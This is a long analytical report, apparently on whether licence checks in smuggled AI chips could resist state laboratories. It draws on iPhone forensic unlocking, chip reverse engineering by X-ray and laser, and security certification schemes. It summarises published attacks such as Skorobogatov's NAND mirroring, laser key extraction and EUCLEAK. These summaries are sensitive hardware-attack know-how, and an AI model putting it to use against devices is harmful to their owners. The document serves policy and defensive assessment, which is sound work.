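A police laboratory can easily spare 22 hours, so the phone also limits guesses. It imposes a one-minute wait after the fourth wrong guess, then waits of 5 minutes, 15 minutes, one hour, three hours and, after the ninth, eight hours, for a total of 12 hours and 21 minutes. The tenth wrong guess disables the phone, and the owner can also set it to erase everything then. Ten guesses have one chance in 100,000 of hitting a random six-digit code. If the phone had no such limit and allowed one guess every eight hours, a million guesses would take more than 900 years.

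The limit works only if an attacker cannot reset the count. In iPhones first released since autumn 2020, a separate storage chip with its own tamper detection keeps the count. For each guess, the Secure Enclave sends this chip a value derived from the passcode and the UID. The chip adds one to the count before checking the value, so an attacker cannot keep a wrong guess from being counted by cutting the power. If the value is right, the chip resets the count and returns a secret that the phone needs to make its keys. If the count passes the limit, the chip erases that secret, and even the correct passcode is then useless.

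After a restart, the keys to much of a phone's data are unavailable until someone enters the passcode. Forensic examiners call this state "before first unlock". Once the owner has unlocked the phone, it keeps more keys available even while the screen is locked. This second state, "after first unlock", potentially gives extraction tools more to work with, according to Origo's *Már a lezárt iPhone sem tartja távol a rendőröket* (2026).

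### The San Bernardino iPhone

In December 2015 the FBI recovered an iPhone 5c from a suspect in the San Bernardino terrorist attack in California. The phone had an A6 chip and no Secure Enclave. According to Apple's security guide, which Gruber (2016) quoted during the dispute that followed, the enclave enforces the delays between passcode attempts on devices with an A7 chip or later. On the 5c, the operating system enforced them.

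*The bumpy road towards iPhone 5c NAND mirroring* (Skorobogatov, 2016) recounts that the FBI asked the NSA to break into the phone and, when the agency could not, asked Apple for a special version of iOS with some security features disabled. Apple refused, and in February 2016 a magistrate judge ordered it to comply. Less than 24 hours before a hearing in March, the Justice Department asked for a delay. Later that month it dropped its demand, saying it had got into the phone, so the case ended without a decision on Apple's objections.

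Outside experts had suggested copying the phone's flash memory, making some guesses, and then restoring the copy to reset the count of guesses. James Comey, then the FBI's director, told reporters on 24 March that this "doesn't work". Skorobogatov then made it work on iPhone 5c samples, with parts that cost under $100. Each cycle gave him six guesses and took about 90 seconds, so trying all 10,000 four-digit codes would take about 42 hours. Preparing several copies in advance cut the cycle to 45 seconds and the total to about 21 hours. A six-digit code would take up to three months.

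Skorobogatov's experiment refutes Comey's statement for that model, though it does not show how the FBI got in. The NSA's failure is also weak evidence that the phone was secure, since one researcher with a small budget found a way in within months. Apple had stored the count of failed passcode attempts in memory that an attacker could copy and restore. Skorobogatov recommended that phones authenticate their memory, and since the A12 chip of 2018 the Secure Enclave has used an encrypted, authenticated link to its storage chip.

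### Boot ROM flaws in 2019 and 2026

In September 2019 a researcher known as axi0mX published checkm8, a flaw in the boot ROM of iPhones from the 4s to the X. Anyone with the phone and a cable could use it to run their own code at start-up, and Apple could not repair phones it had already sold. But on models with a Secure Enclave, checkm8 did not reveal the passcode or the UID. If the owner had not unlocked the phone since its last restart, most of its data stayed encrypted.

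Paradigm Shift, a Barcelona company that makes hacking tools for government agencies, published a similar flaw called usbliter8 in June 2026. It affects the A12 and A13 chips in phones from 2018 and 2019. RBC-Ukraine's *Проблема у самому чипі*, citing TechCrunch, says attackers would need to combine it with several more flaws to reach encrypted data. It also says the big forensic companies probably had comparable private methods long before. If so, the A12 resisted attack for far less time than the almost eight years between its launch and the flaw's publication.

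### Which phones the tools could open

Forensic companies seldom disclose which phone models they can open, so most of the detail comes from leaks. 404 Media's *Leaked Docs Show What Phones Cellebrite Can (and Can’t) Unlock* and *Leaked Documents Show What Phones Secretive Tech ‘Graykey’ Can Unlock* cover 2024 tables from Cellebrite and the maker of Graykey. 404 Media's *Someone Snuck Into a Cellebrite Microsoft Teams Call* reports a third leak, in October 2025, from someone who joined a Cellebrite sales call uninvited.

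| Date | Tool | Open | Closed or limited |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Cellebrite | Some iPhones, mostly older | Many modern iPhones; iPhone 12 and later on some versions of iOS 17 "coming soon" |
| November 2024 | Graykey | iPhone 11, apparently in full | iPhone 12 and later on iOS 18 and 18.0.1: partial data. Pixel 9: partial data, only after first unlock |
| October 2025 | Cellebrite | Google Pixel 6 to 9 on standard Android: some data in both states | No passcode guessing on those Pixels; recent versions of GrapheneOS, a security-focused Android, resisted |
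| March 2026 | Cellebrite | Company claims support for iPhone 17 and iOS 26 | Announcement does not specify the phone's state or the data recovered |

"Partial" may mean very little. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *New leaks on police phone unlocking tech* notes that the Graykey documents did not define the term, and that earlier reporting suggested it could cover information about files but not their contents.

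The line between the iPhone 11 and the iPhone 12 has two plausible explanations. One is that the iPhone 11 has the A13 chip, which usbliter8 affects, and Magnet may have had a similar exploit in 2024. The other is that the iPhone 12 was among the first phones with the storage chip that counts passcode guesses itself. The public reporting on the tables doesn't show which mattered more.

In the privacy forum thread *Is the AFU passcode delay enforced by the OS*, a contributor claims that Cellebrite has exploited the Secure Enclave to get round its delays between passcode guesses. Another thread, *Claims made by forensics companies, their capabilities, and how GrapheneOS fares*, puts the speed at about 12 guesses a second, which is the limit if each guess requires an 80-millisecond calculation. Neither Apple nor Cellebrite has confirmed either claim. If both are right, Cellebrite removed the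 delays but not the calculation. A six-digit code would then last less than a day, and a random code of six letters and digits could still last for years.

### How long new models stay closed

The time it takes to develop a working extraction tool for a new phone varies widely. US agents extracted data from an iPhone X in November 2017, the month it went on sale, most likely with Cellebrite's technology, according to a Forbes report quoted in Schneier on Security's *Cellebrite Unlocks iPhones for the US Government*. The iPhone 17 went on sale in September 2025, and Cellebrite announced support about six months later. A contributor to *Updated Cellebrite iPhone Support Matrix Leak*, another forum thread, says the company is commonly a few months behind new versions of iOS. Others in the thread point out that customers can also send phones to Cellebrite's own laboratories, which may be able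 to open phones that a police station's kit cannot.

Apple has tried to shorten the time in which a seized phone is vulnerable. Since 2018, iPhones have by default blocked data connections from accessories once the phone has been locked for about an hour. In 2024 Apple added an automatic restart for phones left locked for 72 hours, which returns them to the state before first unlock. Police noticed the restarts before they knew the cause. Techdirt's *Apple Snuck In Code That Automatically Reboots Idle IPhones* describes an advisory that told investigators to keep iOS 18 phones away from other seized phones, apparently on the assumption that one phone could make another restart. A Magnet specialist soon found a timer in the code.

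The Secure Enclave runs the timer that restarts the phone, so taking control of the main operating system is not enough to stop it. 9to5Mac reports that if something prevents the normal restart, the phone crashes itself to force one. Even so, Magnet seems to have found a workaround within months. In a leaked training video from early 2025, described in TechRadar's *Report claims cops have breached one of iOS's most secure features*, the company claims that its Graykey Preserve device can hold a phone in the state after first unlock, even if the phone restarts. The security researcher Jiska Classen guessed that the device slows or stops the phone's clock. The models and iOS versions it works on are unknown.

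Cellebrite may be able to get around the block on USB connections. *Possible new Cellebrite iPhone Radio Zero-Day* (Schneier, 2026) discusses a leaked company document describing a product for phones after first unlock. According to the document, the product works from about eight metres away, even with an Apple setting that tightens USB restrictions turned on. The claims about this product and Graykey Preserve come from the companies that sell them, and neither product has been publicly tested.

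### Waiting for a later exploit

Police who cannot open a phone today can store it and try again years later, when its messages may still be useful evidence. A stored phone gets no more security updates, so police can still exploit any flaw found later in its old software. If the phone restarts in storage, they may also need a way to guess the passcode, which is why Magnet and Cellebrite now sell ways to defeat the timer that restarts idle phones.

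Apple can fix only the flaws it knows about, and people who find flaws have a reason not to report them. Antipov (2026), in *Уязвимость в iPhone нашли не для того, чтобы закрыть*, describes an iPhone flaw that its finders rented out instead of reporting to Apple. Companies that sell extraction tools cannot fully control how they are used. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, found forensic evidence that Russia had used Cellebrite's equipment on the iPhone of the opposition politician Andrey Pivovarov. Stanciuc (2026), in *Russia cracked an activist’s iPhone with Cellebrite*, notes that this happened months after Cellebrite said it had cut ties with Russia.

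Waiting suits a detective better than a smuggler, whose AI chips would lose value on the shelf.

### A lock without an ally

Comparing AI chips with phones makes the chips look more secure than they are in other respects. A phone's owner wants the lock to hold, and can choose a long passcode, install updates and switch the phone off before handing it over. The passcode need not be written down anywhere an attacker can find it. The owner of a smuggled AI chip wants the lock to fail and would willingly give the chip to a laboratory to break it.

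An iPhone also needs the correct passcode to calculate the encryption key, so if a fault made the phone accept a wrong passcode, the data would stay encrypted. By contrast, an AI chip's arithmetic circuits work without a usage licence, so a fault that skips the licence check gives the owner full use of the chip.

A chip designer could borrow the phone's method by encrypting some firmware that the chip needs and putting the decryption key in each licence. The issuer would then hold a secret that the owner lacked, at least until the first licence arrived. After that, the chip would have to hold the decrypted firmware to run it. An owner who copied the firmware from one chip would have it permanently and would need only a way to make other chips accept it.

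Police also have to be more careful than a smuggler with a stock of identical chips, because only the suspect's phone holds the evidence. They can practise on phones they buy, as Skorobogatov did with samples from eBay.

A working AI chip is always in something like a phone's state after first unlock, because it has already accepted its licence. If Classen's guess about the clock is right, a licence that expires on a date would be vulnerable to the same attack as Apple's 72-hour timer, but Petrie's off-switch would not, because it counts operations.

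## How far state laboratories can open and read a modern chip

A government with a stock of smuggled AI chips can take some of them apart, unlike a detective with a single phone from a suspect. It can use methods that chipmakers developed to find out why their own products fail.

### From a packaged chip to a circuit diagram

Manufacturers mount processors such as the H100 face down, with the wiring against the package and the back of the silicon towards the heat sink. Removing the heat sink and any lid therefore exposes the back of the chip, usually without damaging it.

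Tracing the circuit is much more destructive. The standard tool is a scanning electron microscope, which can resolve details a few nanometres across. The Paul Scherrer Institute's *New X-ray world record* explains that electrons don't travel far into the material, so each image shows only the surface. The analyst has to strip the chip layer by layer, which ruins it, then use software to line up the images and follow the connections between layers. An H100 has 80 billion transistors, but an analyst who wanted to defeat a licence check would need to examine only the security processors and their boot ROM.

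| Step | What the analyst gets | Effect on the chip |
|---|---|---|
| Opening the package | Access to the silicon | It usually still works |
| Removing layers and photographing each one | Images of wires and transistors | Destroyed |
| Reconstructing the circuit | A wiring diagram, and any data fixed in the wiring | None, because this is computer work |
| Probing with a needle, electron beam or laser | Data inside the chip, including keys | It often still works |
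| Editing with an ion beam | A changed circuit | It works if the edit succeeds |

An attacker who wants the design has to do this work only once. The images could show where the licence check and the glitch detectors are. If the boot ROM's bits are fixed in the wiring, the images could also reveal its code. An error in that code like the one in Nvidia's Tegra X1 would give the attacker a class break.

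Each chip has a different identity key, so an attacker has to repeat the extraction for every chip. The H100's Device Identity Key is stored in fuses, and *Key Extraction Using Thermal Laser Stimulation*, by Lohrke, Tajik and colleagues, cites a report that electron microscopes can read keys stored in fuses. A smuggler who destroyed a GPU to get its key could still use the key to sign false reports, but could answer location checks only for the destroyed GPU. To hide working chips from a location check, the smuggler would need to read their keys without destroying them.

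Altering a circuit is the hardest task, because the attacker must repeat it on every chip and each chip must still work afterwards.

### Imaging with X-rays

X-rays pass through a chip, so they can show its inner layers without removing the outer ones. No available X-ray lens can resolve structures as small as modern transistors, so researchers use ptychography, which replaces the lens with computation. They move the sample through the beam in small overlapping steps and record the pattern of scattered X-rays at each. The overlaps give an algorithm enough information to work out the image. Repeating this from many angles gives a three-dimensional image.

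The best-known results come from the Swiss Light Source, a synchrotron (a ring-shaped particle accelerator that produces very bright X-rays). A 2017 experiment there, published as *High-resolution non-destructive three-dimensional imaging of integrated circuits*, imaged chips of both known and unknown design. *SLS-2*, a paper on the synchrotron's upgrade, describes one of them as an Intel chip. Holler, Odstrcil and Guizar-Sicairos (2019) showed in *Three-dimensional imaging of integrated circuits with macro- to nanoscale zoom* that they could image a flat chip and zoom in on parts of it without first cutting out a sample.

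By 2024 the team had found that a slight wobble in the beam was blurring its images. It removed much of the blur by taking many short exposures at each point and sorting them by beam position. Other groups have worked on less advanced chips. Levine, Alpert and colleagues (2023), in *A tabletop X-ray tomography instrument for nanometer-scale imaging*, used equipment that needs no synchrotron. *BeST* (2026) reports an experiment on a commercial microcontroller at a synchrotron in Hamburg.

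| Experiment | Chip's process | Detail achieved | Sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss Light Source, 2017 | 22 nm (Intel) | 14.6 nm | Region 10 µm across |
| Swiss Light Source, 2019 | 16 nm | 18.9 nm | Flat chip |
| Tabletop instrument, 2023 | 130 nm | X-rays from a 100 nm spot | Region left in place on the wafer |
| Swiss Light Source, 2024 | 7 nm | 4 nm | Under 5 µm wide, cut out with an ion beam |
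| Hamburg, 2026 | 40 nm | Image built from 8.8 nm cubes | Part of a die thinned from the back |

Process names do not give the size of a chip's parts. In TSMC's first 7-nanometre process, the closest wires are about 40 nanometres apart, centre to centre, so a resolution of 4 nanometres is enough to follow the wiring. The 2024 images also showed individual transistors.

This method is too slow to cover the area of a whole AI chip. That image took 40 hours of data collection, according to Physics Today's *Imaging advance enables 3D maps of the smallest microchips* (2024), and a sample 5 micrometres wide covers about 20 square micrometres. An 820-square-millimetre AI chip would need about 42 million such samples, or about 190,000 years of beam time. The synchrotron's upgrade could in theory cut each image to one hour, but the whole chip would still take about 4,800 years.

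A small part of the chip would be much easier to read. An H100 has about 100 million transistors per square millimetre, so a circuit of 40,000 transistors, the size Petrie gives for one off-switch block, would cover about 400 square micrometres. Reading it would take about 21 samples and 35 days at the 2024 speed, or 21 hours at the predicted speed, ignoring the material lost in cutting. The attacker would first have to find the circuit on the chip.

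The 2024 team's assessments of its speed differ in tone, and the later one is the better guide to what a laboratory can do now. Anthony Levi of the University of Southern California said in USC Viterbi's *Researchers demonstrate 3D x-ray imaging of integrated circuits* (2024) that after a few upgrades there was "no real barrier" to selling non-destructive reverse engineering as a service. Aidukas, Phillips and colleagues, including Levi, wrote in *High-resolution, Data-driven 3D X-ray Imaging of Microchips using Ptychography* (2025) that such methods lacked the throughput for large-scale chip inspection, and that the depth in focus shrinks with the square of the resolution. Going from 15 to 4 nanometres cuts that depth by a factor of about 14, of which their new reconstruction method recovers a factor of at least ten.

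Equipment that fits in an ordinary laboratory is far behind. *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector* (2026) reports an instrument that can image 160-nanometre features, and reports that the industry has no great options for fast, non-destructive, in-house imaging below 500 nanometres. But *3D atomic-scale metrology of strain relaxation and roughness in Gate-All-Around transistors* describes an electron imaging method that resolves atomic detail in prototype next-generation transistors, so seeing a small enough piece of an advanced chip is no longer the obstacle.

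### Reading data through the back of the chip

Silicon is transparent to near-infrared light, so a laser can reach the transistors through the back of the chip. A transistor reflects light slightly differently as it switches. An attacker can measure the reflected light to follow data inside the chip without touching a wire.

In *On the Power of Optical Contactless Probing* (2017), Tajik, Lohrke and colleagues tested the technique on a commercial 28-nanometre FPGA. An FPGA loads its circuit design from outside memory each time it starts, and buyers can encrypt the design to stop competitors copying it. The researchers located the part of the chip that handled the data after decryption and read the design there, without recovering the key. They did not have to polish or otherwise prepare the chip, and the optical analysis, including working out the relevant parts of the hardware, took less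 than ten working days.

A year later Lohrke and colleagues extracted the key itself from a 20-nanometre FPGA whose maker had added defences against other physical attacks. The key was stored in a small battery-powered memory. A transistor warmed by a laser generates a tiny voltage, which changes the current a memory cell draws from the battery. The change depends on whether the cell holds a 0 or a 1. The researchers read all 256 bits in a single scan. The FPGA was switched off apart from the battery supply, so its countermeasures could not work. Developing the attack took under seven hours, and the researchers assumed that an attacker would rent the microscope from a failure-analysis laboratory or a university.

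They also assumed that the attacker would practise on another chip of the same type, which would be easy for anyone with a warehouse of identical GPUs. But that exact method would not work on a key held only in fuses, because there is no battery-powered memory to scan. An attacker would have to capture the key when the security processor loaded it.

*Chypnosis* (2025) describes a newer technique, laser logic state imaging, that can reveal data even when it is not changing. The attacker makes the supply voltage ripple at a known frequency, and transistors that are on then show up in the reflected light while those that are off do not. The paper's experiments used 28-nanometre chips.

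Whether these optical attacks would work on an H100 depends on how tightly the light must be focused. *Benchmarking at the Frontier of Hardware Security* (2020) argues that at 7 nanometres and below, optical tools struggle to distinguish individual gates even with special lenses, because each bright spot is often a cluster of many gates. At the H100's density, a spot one micrometre across would cover about 80 transistors. Tajik and colleagues had earlier called it a "myth" that small features protect a chip, because their optics worked at 28 nanometres with a resolution of only about one micrometre. An attacker does not need to resolve every transistor if the signal of interest can be distinguished from those around it. But their result covers only one older process, and nobody appears to have published a case of reading a key optically from a chip made at 7 nanometres or below.

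### Whether small features stop circuit editing

Chip designers use focused ion beams to repair prototypes, which is cheaper than making another batch. They thin the silicon from the back to within a few micrometres of the circuit, then cut a wire or add a new one. An attacker could use the same machine to disable a licence check.

Petrie argues that the small features of modern chips help protect them, because on processes below 7 nanometres they are smaller than "the resolution of most common FIB editing tools", such as gallium beams. This is reasonable for gallium, up to a point. A gallium beam can be focused to around 5 nanometres, which is finer than the spacing of the wires, but it cuts a hole wider than itself, and stray gallium damages the surrounding material.

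Helium and neon beams do better than gallium because they focus more tightly, although they remove material slowly and helium can make the silicon beneath swell. Commercial engineers already edit advanced chips. In *Low kV Backside Circuit Edit Workflow*, Haimson presents work at Annapurna Labs, the Amazon subsidiary that designs the company's AI chips, using a low-energy ion beam on advanced processes. The source is an equipment maker's publicity for a talk, so it is good evidence that companies attempt such edits but not of how often they succeed. A state laboratory could buy or build a tool at least as good.

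The number of blocks in Petrie's off-switch protects it better than the chip's small features do. If each edit took an hour, an invented but generous figure, 10,000 edits would take one machine about 14 months per chip. Ansari points out that the blocks would lie exposed across the chip with no sealed boundary around them, but an attacker would still have to edit each one. A chip that makes its licence decision in a single security processor lacks this protection, and one or two good edits might be enough to defeat it.

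Optical reading has trouble distinguishing neighbouring transistors on a modern chip. Circuit editing with an ion beam can come much closer to the necessary precision, but it takes longer the more places there are to cut.

### Power wiring on the back, and stacked memory

The next generation of chips will be harder to read optically because chipmakers are moving the power wiring to the back of the silicon to leave more room for signals at the front. According to Electronics360, this covers the back with dense metal and removes the access that engineers use for laser probing and ion-beam edits. *Determining Optimal FIB Access Points using DFT-guided Simulation Data* says that the most important laser and light-emission techniques will stop working on these chips.

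Chipmakers need to debug their chips, so they are developing tools that can work around power wiring on the back. Electron-beam probing needs a clear line of sight to the target, so an ion beam must first cut holes, while X-rays can penetrate the metal. Semiconductor Engineering's *X-Ray Device Alteration (XDA) of Flip-Chip Packaged FinFET Devices* reports on work by researchers at Nvidia and the instrument company Sigray. The wiring may delay attackers for a few years, until those tools are on sale, but it does not protect the H100, which was designed without it.

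Packaging several pieces of silicon together can hide some circuits and expose others. Petrie suggests hiding security blocks in the logic layer of a memory stack, where they would be hard to reach. But data moving between the pieces has to cross an interposer, a slab of silicon that carries the wires between them. *Evaluating Vulnerability of Chiplet-Based Systems to Contactless Probing Techniques* (2024) tested an AMD/Xilinx FPGA built this way and found that the circuits driving the interposer's wires were easier to probe with a laser than those inside the chip. The H100 exchanges unencrypted data with its memory over an interposer. Nobody seems to have shown this attack on a GPU, and a GPU's memory traffic is much faster than the signals in most probing experiments.

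### What is documented about states

In 1994 NSA officials said that defeating the Clipper chip's package would take the resources of a national laboratory. The Intercept (2015), using documents from the NSA whistleblower Edward Snowden, reported that researchers at Sandia National Laboratories were working on Apple's phones in 2011 and had presented their research at the Jamboree, a secret annual conference sponsored by the CIA.

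Two presentations in 2011 described ways to extract the GID key from Apple's A4 processor. Apple builds the same GID key into every processor of a given model and uses it to encrypt start-up firmware. One presentation proposed measuring the chip's power use and electromagnetic emissions. The abstract of the other, *Secure key extraction by physical de-processing of Apple's A4 processor*, proposed taking the chip apart. Its presenters had concluded from published reverse-engineering reports that Samsung probably made the A4. They planned to compare it with known Samsung products to find where the key was stored, which they suspected was in fuses.

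According to the abstract, the intelligence agencies wanted the GID key because they depended on "a very small number of security flaws", which Apple kept fixing. By destroying a few chips to extract the key, they could have decrypted the firmware, searched it for new flaws, and used those on every iPhone 4, iPod touch and iPad with an A4. Governments would have the same reason to attack an AI chip whose firmware was encrypted under a key shared by every chip of that model.

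The documents do not show that the attempt to extract the GID key worked. The abstract says "if successful" and promises a report on "progress made to date". Jonathan Zdziarski, a specialist in iPhone forensics, read it as speculative research that was not ready for use, and pointed out that the key could not unlock an individual user's data. That is true of phones, but an attacker on a governed AI chip would want the firmware, which such a key protects. The 2012 conference included another Apple talk, on the A5 processor, but the programme gave no details.

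The Intercept also quotes the classified US intelligence budget. One project for defeating commercial security products received $35 million in 2012 and had more than 200 staff. It was meant to develop capabilities against 50 products by the end of 2013. The funding comes to less than $175,000 per person, which would leave little for building laboratories. The project presumably relied on existing facilities, and the budget mentions partnerships with national laboratories.

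Published work from state laboratories shows the minimum they can do. Sandia staff worked with NIST on the 2023 tabletop instrument, which imaged a circuit made with a 130-nanometre process, new around 2001. The Swiss experiments were far ahead of that instrument. A classified programme may be able to do more than either, although no public evidence shows that one is far ahead of the Swiss.

China is the most important state to assess for smuggled AI chips, but nothing comparable to the Snowden documents appears to have leaked about its laboratories, so their abilities have to be inferred. SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, produces chips on a 7-nanometre-class process and almost certainly needs instruments for examining them. China also has synchrotrons, and Mirko Holler of the Swiss team told Physics Today that its method could improve resolution at essentially any facility in the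 world that does ptychography. Christopher Soghoian, then of the American Civil Liberties Union, made a similar argument to The Intercept: if researchers funded by the US government could find such flaws, Chinese, Russian and Israeli researchers quite likely could too. Planners can reasonably assume that China can trace selected parts of an H100. It is unknown whether China can extract keys from a working H100 or edit one reliably.

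### Routes that need no microscope

In the best-documented theft of keys held in tamper-resistant chips, intelligence agencies took the keys from the manufacturer without opening any chips. According to The Intercept, the NSA and its British counterpart GCHQ broke into the internal networks of Gemalto, the world's largest maker of SIM cards, cyberstalked its employees, and stole large numbers of the keys that encrypt mobile phone traffic. The SIM cards' own protection couldn't prevent this because Gemalto had needed a copy of each key.

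Server processors are exposed in the same way, because Intel keeps a copy of each processor's root key. Nvidia has not made public how it handles the H100's private keys at the factory. If the equipment that burns them into the fuses ever holds them in readable form, an intruder or a bribed technician could collect thousands without damaging a chip. This is an inference. Keys taken this way would also meet a smuggler's need for both the key and a working GPU.

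A laboratory with stolen design files could skip most of the layer-by-layer tracing, and the Lapsus$ break-in showed that Nvidia's network is a possible source of them. Paying an insider, as Tim May suggested for Clipper, is also plausible for a chip that thousands of engineers have worked on.

A state could also change the chip before anyone buys it. Petrie notes that modern chips contain many circuit blocks bought from other companies, and each supplier is a possible point of attack. *Hardware Design and Security in the Era of Chiplets and LLMs* (2026) adds that designs made of several pieces of silicon often put the root of trust in one of them, which an untrusted manufacturer can compromise. Design tools are another route. The Jamboree researchers claimed to have altered Xcode, Apple's tool for writing apps, so that it could insert back doors into anything built with it. The documents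 do not explain how the agencies would have persuaded or tricked developers into using the altered version.

Petrie would check a sample of finished chips for such changes, and Levi proposes comparing X-ray images with the original design. If the attacker changed the masks, every chip made from them would carry the alteration, so inspectors would need to examine only one. If only one chip in a hundred had been altered, they would need to examine about 300 to have a 95 per cent chance of including a bad one (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95). Unlike a foreign laboratory reverse-engineering a stolen chip, inspectors would have the design to compare against. But they would have to check the whole of each chip, and X-ray imaging is too slow for this to be practical, while an attacker can stop after finding one useful circuit.

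## Whether FIPS 140 and Common Criteria certificates predict tamper resistance

A government that wanted to know whether an AI chip's security hardware could resist tampering by the chip's owner would probably ask for a certificate, as buyers of bank cards and encryption equipment do. Most certificates come from two schemes. FIPS 140 is the US federal standard for cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that holds keys and encrypts with them. Common Criteria is an international standard for security products of all kinds, and more than thirty countries recognise its certificates (Patel, 2026, *SoK*). In both schemes, the manufacturer pays an accredited laboratory to test the product, and a government body reviews the result.

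### The four levels of FIPS 140

Utimaco (2021), which makes cryptographic modules, lists what each level of FIPS 140-2, the 2001 version, requires physically:

| Level | Physical protection |
|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary production-grade equipment |
| 2 | Locks or tamper evidence |
| 3 | Sensors on covers and doors, and a response when someone opens them |
| 4 | Sensors around the whole module, and protection against abnormal operating conditions |

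Modules at levels 3 and 4 are meant to respond to tampering by erasing their keys. At level 4, drilling through a side wall should trigger this as reliably as opening the lid. The standard, as quoted in DataLocker's *FIPS 140-2 levels explained*, calls for "a very high probability" of detecting penetration from any direction. It recommends level 4 for places without physical protection, which would include a rival's laboratory. But it doesn't specify the attacker's budget, and NIST describes the levels as qualitative.

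The newer version, FIPS 140-3, has stronger requirements against attacks that leave the package closed. According to AMD's *Physical Security*, a level 3 module must either react to abnormal conditions, such as extreme voltage, or pass rigorous tests under them. A level 4 module must react to them and resist fault injection. FIPS 140-3 also has a separate area for non-invasive security, which *Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules* (Lee, Smid and Snouffer, 2001) did not include.

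### Assurance and strength

In a Common Criteria evaluation, a laboratory tests a product only against a document in which the manufacturer states what the product does, which threats it resists and where its boundary lies. Evaluation Assurance Levels, from EAL1 to EAL7, grade how much evidence the manufacturer supplied and how thoroughly the laboratory checked it. A higher level gives buyers more reason to trust the manufacturer's claims, but the product may still be easy to defeat if those claims are weak.

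*sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a certified network camera whose evaluation assumed that attackers could not connect a device to the camera's local network. At a higher EAL, the laboratory would have examined the camera more carefully under the same assumption.

Common Criteria grades resistance to attack through a separate vulnerability analysis with five levels. The highest, AVA_VAN.5, requires resistance to attackers with "high attack potential". The US scheme has dropped Evaluation Assurance Levels (EALs) and evaluates every product in a category against the same list of requirements. Patel says the vulnerability analysis in these evaluations typically consists of searching public sources for known flaws and testing whether an attacker with limited time and standard equipment could exploit them. Such a certificate is almost no evidence that a product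 would resist attack by a state laboratory.

### Scoring an attack

For smartcards and similar chips, evaluators quantify "high attack potential" by adding points for the effort of developing an attack and for the effort of repeating it on another device. *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), a draft from the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, gives the current method.

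*EUCLEAK* (Roche, 2024) describes an attack on Infineon security chips that copied the private key from a YubiKey 5, a small device for logging in to websites. The chip signs with ECDSA, which involves dividing by a secret number k, and the time this division took depended on the numbers involved. Infineon had disguised k by multiplying it by a random number, but that number was small enough to find by trying every possibility. After studying a programmable smartcard with a similar chip, Roche recorded the YubiKey's electromagnetic emissions for a few minutes and recovered the key after about a day of computing.

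Candid.Technology's *Yubikey security keys found vulnerable to side-channel attacks* reports that the researcher's equipment cost €11,000. The points below are illustrative, not an official rating, and assume that he used fewer than ten samples.

| Factor | Developing the attack | Repeating it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Over a month: 5 | Over a day, under a week: 4 |
| Expertise | Expert: 5 | Proficient, following instructions: 2 |
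| Knowledge of the product | Public: 0 | Public: 0 |
| Access to samples | Fewer than 10: 0 | Fewer than 10: 0 |
| Equipment | Specialised (€10,000 to €200,000): 3 | Specialised: 4 |
| Use of a similar, more open product | 2 | Not counted |
| Total | 15 | 10 |

The attack scores 25 in total, at the bottom of the moderate range of 25 to 30. Scores of 16 to 20 count as basic, 21 to 24 as enhanced-basic, and 31 or more as high. To pass AVA_VAN.5, a chip must have no known attack that scores below 31. A more generous evaluator could give 7 points for the several kinds of expertise needed to develop the attack and 4 for the expert needed to repeat it. That would raise the total to 29, which is still below 31.

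The "high" band has no upper limit, which makes it less useful for judging resistance to states. Suppose an attack needs several experts, several machines costing over €200,000 each, and more than a month both to develop and to repeat, all of which a state laboratory could have. The attack would score (5 + 7 + 7) + (8 + 6 + 8) = 41, so a chip vulnerable to it could still pass at the highest level.

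If developing an attack reveals a master key shared by all devices, ENISA gives no points for repeating the attack. The 41-point attack would then score only 19, which is rated basic. The rule would have applied to Clipper's family key.

The method also treats an attack as impractical, and therefore rates it as high, if developing it takes more than 2,000 samples. The threshold is lower for products made in small numbers. This limit makes sense for a criminal buying bank cards, but the smuggler in CNAS's Malaysian case had 2,400 AI chips.

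Evaluators also have limited time for testing. ENISA suggests about three person-months of attack testing for a new chip, but Tarnovsky took at least six months to break into the Infineon chip.

### Certified products that researchers broke

The EUCLEAK flaw was within what the laboratories had tested. It was in the signing code, which is central to a security chip's work, and it leaked information through emissions, a standard test target. According to Infineon's marketing, which Roche quotes, the chip family can reach EAL6+. Roche estimates that the flaw went undetected for 14 years and through about 80 evaluations at high assurance levels. heise online's *EUCLEAK* reports that some products certified by Germany's information security office apparently had the flaw and had to be recertified with updated software.

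ROCA, published in 2017, was a flaw in an Infineon library that generated keys for RSA, a common method of signing and encrypting. An RSA private key consists of two secret prime numbers, and the public key contains their product. The library chose primes with a hidden mathematical pattern. For common key sizes, anyone who knew the pattern could work out the primes from the public key, without access to the card. The certificates listed the library by version number, so this flaw was also in the evaluated product. Some of the affected chips had been evaluated for resistance to high attack potential, but the evaluators had not thought of this attack.

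Certificates also made it hard to tell who had the flawed library. In June 2017 a notice to EU governments named two affected products. The Estonian identity card used the same library on a different certified chip, so the notice did not alert Estonia's government, which learned of the problem in September. Janovsky and colleagues later linked 16 certificates directly to the ROCA vulnerability and found another 119 that referred to those 16.

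TPM-FAIL showed that an STMicroelectronics TPM with both Common Criteria and FIPS 140-2 certificates leaked its key through variations in how long it took to sign. The flaw was inside the tested product, in one of the chip's main functions.

In another case, a certified smartcard built on a certified library was still insecure. The library, from Atmel, offered secure and fast versions of its signing functions, and its documents stated that the fast ones had no protection against power analysis. The card, Athena IDProtect, leaked its keys through timing, probably because its designers had used the fast functions by mistake.

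The clearest case of a flaw outside what the laboratory tested is in the IBM 4758, a sealed module that banks used to protect keys and PINs. It was the first product to reach FIPS 140 level 4. In 2001 Mike Bond and Richard Clayton of Cambridge University extracted its keys by sending permitted commands to the banking software inside. The commands let them create thousands of DES keys, and finding any one of them was enough to extract the rest. DES has 2⁵⁶ possible keys, so an attacker who had created 2¹⁴ (16,384) keys, for example, would expect to find one after about 2⁵⁶ / 2¹⁴ = 2⁴² tries. A $995 circuit board could do this within days.

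The attack required an insider's permissions and a short session with the module. It involved no drilling, so the enclosure's sensors had nothing to detect. The level 4 validation covered the hardware and its basic start-up software, not the banking software.

### What the certificate data show

These cases are famous because the products had certificates, so they cannot be used to estimate how often certified products fail. Janovsky and colleagues tried to measure this by matching Common Criteria certificates to the US government's database of known vulnerabilities. Of 5,356 certificates, 362 (about 7 per cent) matched at least one vulnerability. About 41 per cent of the matched vulnerabilities were already public before the certification date. Some of these may have been in parts of a product that the evaluation did not cover, which the matching could not take into account.

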